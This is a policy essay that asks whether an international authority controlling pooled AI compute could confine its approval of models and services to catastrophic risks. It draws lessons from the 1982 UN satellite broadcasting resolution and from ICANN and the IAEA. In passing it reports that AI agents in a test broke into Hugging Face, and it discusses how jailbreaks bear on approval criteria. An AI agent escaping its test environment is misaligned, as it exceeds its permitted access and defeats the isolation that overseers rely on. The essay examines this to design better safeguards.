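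Britain argued that the United Nations could stop discussing the question because the plan had settled it. The United States and West Germany supported the proposal, although all three had declared that signing the plan did not mean accepting a principle of prior consent. Most countries wanted political rules as well. A technical body had largely decided whether one country could broadcast into another, but it had not formally decided who had the right to do so. This is a useful warning for AI governance, because limits on chips or bandwidth could settle a dispute over AI services in the same way.

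On 10 December 1982 the General Assembly adopted resolution 37/92 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union, China, India and most developing countries voted for it. The United States, Japan, Israel and ten Western European countries, including Britain and West Germany, voted against it. Canada and Sweden, which had helped start the discussion, abstained.

The UN General Assembly's 1982 resolution, *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites*, calls for broadcasting that respects both national sovereignty and everyone's right to seek, receive and impart information. A country planning a service for another country should notify that country and consult it on request. The service should begin only after these steps and "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements". Only the International Telecommunication Union's rules apply to signals that unavoidably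 spill over into other countries.

Even the supporters disagreed about what this meant. In the UN General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982), Mexico's delegate said his country's vote depended on reading the text as requiring prior agreement. Chile's delegate regretted that the negotiators had not clearly established that principle. Turkey voted in favour on the understanding that governments would apply the text consistently with freedom of information. Ecuador's delegate argued that freedom required a real choice, and that a captive audience "whose only option is that of turning off the television set" did not have one.

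The delegates also disagreed about how the Assembly had reached its decision. France could have accepted the text with some reservations, but abstained because the majority had forced a vote instead of seeking consensus. Its delegate warned that governments would pay less attention to the result. Colombia's delegate answered that a consensus rule must not become a veto for the most powerful countries.

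The resolution was not binding, and satellite television spread across borders without a general system of consent. In 1989 the Luxembourg satellite Astra began carrying Sky's channels to British homes, on frequencies outside the 1977 plan. The same year, the European Community told its members to allow television broadcasts from one another if they met common minimum standards, which the country of origin would enforce.

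Other governments controlled reception instead. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993. The next year Rupert Murdoch's Star TV, which wanted to do business in China, dropped the BBC's news channel from its service there after BBC programmes angered the Chinese government. China's control of its own territory and its value as a market gave it much of what prior consent would have. The European Commission's power over AI models has a similar basis.

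Governments in the satellite dispute wanted to keep a foreign service out, but under pooled compute they might want a service that someone else refuses to let them run. This is where the comparison with AI fails most clearly. The 1982 resolution touches on the problem of refused access by calling for access to satellite technology without discrimination, but only "on terms mutually agreed by all concerned", which lets the supplier decline.

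A foreign chatbot is also easier to block than a satellite signal, because users usually reach it through local networks and often need an account. But losing it could do more damage, because a hospital that relied on one model for its daily work might have no replacement ready, while viewers who lost a foreign channel still had their own country's television.

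## Could approval be confined to catastrophic risks?

A country would lose much less control over ordinary AI services if the authority could refuse only models that might help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the creation of superintelligence. Negotiators could easily state that aim in an agreement, but they would find it harder to write a rule that stops dangerous models without giving the authority power over harmless services, and harder still to keep later officials from widening the rule.

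### Three rules and three services

An agreement could apply one of three rules to work on declared chips:

- Under a prohibited list, everything may run unless it appears on a published list, such as training above a certain size.
- Under a capability test, the authority checks each model for dangerous abilities before anyone may run it.
- Under a service licence, each product needs the authority's permission, which can depend on the provider, the customers and the countries involved.

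Suppose three organisations want to use declared chips. A charity has a chatbot that explains how to vote and what each party proposes, running on an open-weight model that has been public for two years. A developer has a new model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A third company offers an AI companion that talks to users like a friend or partner, which some countries have banned.

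| Service | Prohibited list | Capability test | Service licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election chatbot | It runs without review. | It runs, because the old model passes. | The authority decides whether voters may use it. |
| Cyber model | It runs, if its training was legal. | The authority can refuse it or demand safeguards. | The authority decides who may use it and for what. |
| Companion app | It runs, and each country can ban it. | It runs if its model passes, and each country can ban it. | The authority has to take sides between countries. |

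If the authority had only a prohibited list, it would miss the danger from the cyber model. It could add "attacking computers without the owner's permission" to the list, but a security firm testing a client's network may send the model almost the same prompts as a criminal attacking that network. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the conversations and check whether the network's owner had given permission.

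A capability test would catch the cyber model, but simply refusing to approve it would also deny it to people who want to find and repair flaws. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos, which it offered only to selected partners. If the authority allowed a model only for vetted defenders, the authority might start reviewing the customer list, and the capability test would become a service licence. It could avoid this by setting standards for vetting and security and letting the company choose any customers who met them.

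The authority could also miss dangers that appear during testing. Testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, so the agreement would need to exempt test environments. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test at the time. The exemption would have to require strong isolation from the internet, and inspectors would have to check that isolation.

The election chatbot might give voters the wrong date or quietly favour a party, and a test for cyber or biological abilities would not reveal either fault. These faults could damage an election, but national courts and election officials can deal with them. Under a service licence, an international body would have to judge election information. If the United States and China ran that body, either could block a chatbot in a third country's election.

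Even a capability test could accidentally keep the chatbot from voters. Training the model further on new voting rules would change its weights, so it might need a new test. If the charity applied three weeks before the election and the review took 30 days, approval would come nine days after the vote. The charity could avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and supplying the voting rules as text with each question.

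The companion app might harm users who become too attached to it, particularly children. National regulators can already require age checks or ban it, so an international licence would add little protection. If a licence required every member's consent, one country's ban would apply in all of them. If the authority licensed the app country by country, it would mostly repeat decisions governments had already made. The authority could help a country enforce a ban by denying chips to an app that illegally served people there from abroad, but a government could then ask for the same help against a foreign news chatbot.

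Of the three services, only the cyber model could plausibly cause a catastrophe across borders. A capability test is the narrowest of the three rules that would cover it. The authority could narrow the test further by exempting models no more capable than those already public, so the charity would not need a review.

Confining approval to catastrophic risks would also mean far fewer decisions. Between 50 and 100 models were above the draft agreement's training limit in mid-2025, whereas China alone had listed roughly 1,400 AI services and applications by May 2026. However, training size is a crude way to choose which models to test, because a small model built to design viruses could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. The agreement would need to name such specialised models separately.

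### Four limits, applied to June 2026

Even under a narrow test, officials could delay or suspend a model, or demand information, without good reason. Four written limits could make that harder. We can test them against the events of June 2026 by supposing that an authority had wanted to suspend Fable and Mythos under an agreement that included these limits.

#### Published criteria

The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the government's concern. A published criterion could have allowed suspension only if people could use the model, with its safeguards in place, for attacks that no public model could perform. On Anthropic's account, Fable would have passed, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. A criterion would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and White House adviser David Sacks over the weakness, but independent testers could have investigated it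 by running both models on the same software.

The wording of the approval rule would matter a great deal. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of blocked abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If so, a rule against all jailbreaks would stop every new model, even if officials published it and applied it equally. But a rule against only universal jailbreaks could miss a narrow one that unlocked a single, very dangerous ability. Officials would do better to measure how much damage an attacker could do than to count jailbreaks.

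The criterion would also have to specify whether the testers consider only the model or also its users. If they considered only the model, Mythos might fail even though few people could misuse it. If they also considered the users, the authority would again need some information about customers.

#### Deadlines

A rule that approved a model automatically after 30 days would not have helped Fable, which was already public when the letter arrived. It might have helped OpenAI with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had agreed to an informal request, and a deadline applies only to a formal application. An agreement could forbid officials from asking for delays outside the procedure, but a company that wanted to stay on good terms with them might not complain if they did.

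Automatic approval could also let a dangerous model through unexamined if the authority had too few testers. The review period should therefore begin only once the developer has supplied everything on a published list, and the authority could extend it once if it gave written reasons.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a weaker provision, a "presumption of approval" for sales of AI chips between members. Officials should normally approve such a sale, but the seller must wait until they do.

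#### No access to customer data

This limit would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the government could name two models without knowing anything about Anthropic's users. But it would have stopped an authority from separating foreign customers from American ones itself, so unless the company already had reliable records, the authority could only have suspended the models for everyone or for no one. The limit would make discrimination by nationality harder, though it would leave the authority with a blunt choice.

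The limit should also cover what the authority can make companies collect. Anthropic already required that customer data for Fable be kept for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. An authority could order every company to keep such records for a year, even if it never looked at them itself. Police or intelligence agencies could then demand them under national law.

Scher and colleagues protect sensitive user data in a footnote to their commentary, while an article of the draft requires sharing everything with the American and Chinese governments. To protect users, negotiators would have to move the privacy rule into the articles and make an exception to the duty to share.

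#### Emergency suspensions that lapse

If the suspension of 12 June had lapsed after seven days, Fable could have returned on 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted its controls. A thirty-day limit would have made no difference, because it would have run until 12 July. Seven days should have been enough to compare the models on the reported technique. But Fable would probably have returned without its new filter, which would have been a mistake if the danger was as serious as Sacks believed. An independent panel could extend a suspension after seeing the evidence.

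No clause in the draft agreement stops the head of the technical body from using the thirty-day emergency powers to make the same change again on the thirty-first day. A ban on repeating an emergency measure without new evidence would prevent this.

#### A limit that the government went around

The United States had one written limit in June, an executive order on voluntary reviews that ruled out mandatory licences. The Commerce Department got around it with an export-law order that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. Limits on an international authority could fail in the same way if a member government could still restrict the same models through its own laws.

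### How ICANN's limit has held

ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the names and numbers that let computers find each other on the internet. Most websites depend on this system, so anyone who wanted to control what people publish would have reason to seek ICANN's help. Most large AI services would depend on declared chips in much the same way.

The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) forbid ICANN to act outside its technical mission. Outside that mission, it may not "impose rules and restrictions on" services that use internet names and numbers, or on their content. This limit was part of the reforms made before the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN in 2016.

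In February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke domain endings that Russia uses, such as .ru. It also asked ICANN to arrange for the security certificates of websites using those endings to be cancelled, and to shut down some of the servers in Russia that help computers look up addresses (Marby, 2022).

Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later. In his letter, which Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes, he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". Its policies did not let it disconnect one country's domains because another country asked. He warned that doing so would permanently damage trust in the system. The organisation that distributes internet addresses in Europe also refused to revoke addresses it had supplied to Russian organisations.

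ICANN kept to its rules when many people would have welcomed an exception. But the case is only moderate evidence that written limits work, because ICANN could not have done everything Ukraine asked. For instance, Domain Name Wire notes that it could not revoke security certificates. The draft agreement allows an AI authority to have a switch for every declared chip, and an authority that had one would find it harder to tell a government that it could not help.

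Slower pressure has come from ICANN's contracts with the companies that run domain endings. *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture* describes how ICANN added terms affecting content to its programme for new endings, after governments asked for them when the programme was already under way. ICANN did not put these terms through its usual consensus process. In contracts from the 2012 round, the operator of .sucks agreed to ban cyberbullying and the operator of .music agreed to ban piracy. The bylaws adopted in 2016 protect these older promises from legal challenge within ICANN.

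In December 2023 ICANN asked its members whether companies applying for new domain endings could make similar promises, which ICANN would enforce. Domain Incite's *ICANN* reports that business and intellectual property groups were in favour, arguing that holding a company to its own voluntary promise is different from regulating content. Companies that sell domain names disagreed. They gave the example of a .backyardchickens ending that banned content about roosters, where someone would have to decide whether a breeder could show a picture of the rooster that had fathered the hens. A group representing non-commercial internet users threatened to sue.

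ICANN's board sided with the opponents in June 2024. It decided that the bylaws did not allow it to accept new promises restricting content, and ruled out paying another organisation to enforce them. Becky Burr, a board member, added that if a review panel struck down one such promise, all the others might become invalid too.

The limit held partly because ICANN's board could not remove it alone. An amendment needs the support of at least three of the five groups that oversee ICANN, with no more than one against, and only one group clearly supported a change. Opponents could also challenge ICANN before an independent panel. A clause copied from ICANN's bylaws would be much weaker in the draft AI agreement, because the United States and China could amend any limit between themselves and a company would have no panel to turn to.

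The dispute over voluntary promises also matters for AI, because a company that wanted fast approval might offer to block a political subject, and the authority could then enforce a promise it had never demanded. It can also be hard to tell a voluntary promise from a forced one. Anthropic, for example, agreed to work with the US government on future releases after the government had shut down two of the company's models. The agreement could therefore forbid the authority to accept or enforce promises outside its mission.

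### How the nuclear inspectors' limit has held

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits information rather than content, letting the agency require only the minimum it needs to do its job. That job is also narrow. The IAEA's agreement with Iran, which follows the model, provides for inspections of nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts it to nuclear weapons.

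The model agreement also requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and generally forbids it to pass what it learns to other governments. Scher and colleagues cite the protection of secrets as a precedent and note that agency staff can face criminal penalties for leaks, but they do not adopt the restriction on sharing.

What counts as "minimum information" depends on the job. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA checked its declared sites. The agency then paid more attention to undeclared nuclear material and needed more information to find it. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional agreement under which inspectors can interview operators and visit more places to look for such material.

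The original limit did not prevent the expansion, but the IAEA had to ask for consent because countries could decide whether to sign the additional agreement. When the agency later planned to tailor inspections to each country, some governments worried that it might widen its powers by reinterpreting agreements they had already signed. In a document on those plans, the agency gave assurances that they would not change how it interpreted existing rights and obligations, and promised to treat all countries with the same type of agreement consistently (IAEA, 2014).

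An AI authority could expand in much the same way. If its only task were to find large training runs, it might need only power readings, network traffic and a record of computing jobs. If members later asked it to stop models from doing forbidden research, it could also need users' prompts. A clause limiting the authority to the minimum information it needs would therefore protect those users only as long as its task stayed the same. Under the nuclear model, each country could at least refuse the new task, whereas the draft AI agreement would let two governments impose it on everyone.

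The article requires only the Executive Council's agreement for an amendment, although Scher and colleagues describe this process as demanding. In their commentary, they call for "substantial support from the parties" and warn that overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions on the public.

### The risk of authoritarian control

Critics of pooled compute can object more broadly that a government has a powerful tool against its opponents if it knows where every large group of chips is and can turn them off. It could deny AI services to a hostile newspaper or a rebellious region while its own ministries kept theirs. An agreement between the United States and China would also give those two governments joint power over everyone else's chips.

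Scher and colleagues accept that people could misuse parts of their plan for authoritarian purposes, including the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that continuing without an agreement carries a far greater risk. If a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world with little public oversight, and they might use it to take power permanently. Preventing superintelligence would give societies time to build institutions that could govern it.

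The reply is reasonable for someone who believes that superintelligence may arrive soon and that its makers could control it. Scher and colleagues, however, mainly worry that nobody will be able to control it and everyone will die. That worry also supports a pause, but it does not address authoritarianism. A reader who expects superintelligence to take many decades has less reason to accept the reply, because monitoring would begin now to prevent a danger that is still far away.

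The reply also compares a pause with a race, so it cannot by itself justify control over inference. Members could limit training and leave services alone, or limit training and also require approval for services. Either agreement would stop a company from building superintelligence through a huge training run. To justify the additional power, supporters would have to identify a danger that remains when only training is limited and that approving services would reduce.

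AI research by existing models may pose a catastrophic risk, because it could undermine the limit on training. If so, Scher and colleagues' argument could justify controls on that research, but it would not justify licences for election chatbots or companion apps, which have no comparable effect on the AI race.

The objection becomes more serious the longer the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades, so officials who had no part in the negotiations would inherit its powers. If, for illustration, the chance that some government seriously abused those powers were 1% a year, the chance of at least one such abuse over thirty years would be about 26%.

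Scher and colleagues suggest reducing this risk through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency, but their draft provides these unevenly. The American and Chinese vetoes protect each government from the other but do little to protect American or Chinese citizens whose own government misuses its register of chips. No article requires the technical body to publish its reasons for refusing a training run. ICANN, by comparison, must publish most board resolutions within two business days and make its reasons public.

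Stronger safeguards could slow the authority down, and Scher and colleagues want it to act quickly because AI changes so fast. But speed matters much more for some decisions than for others. The agreement could let the United States and China tighten training limits within days, and require most other members to consent before the authority gained any new power over models, services or users' data.
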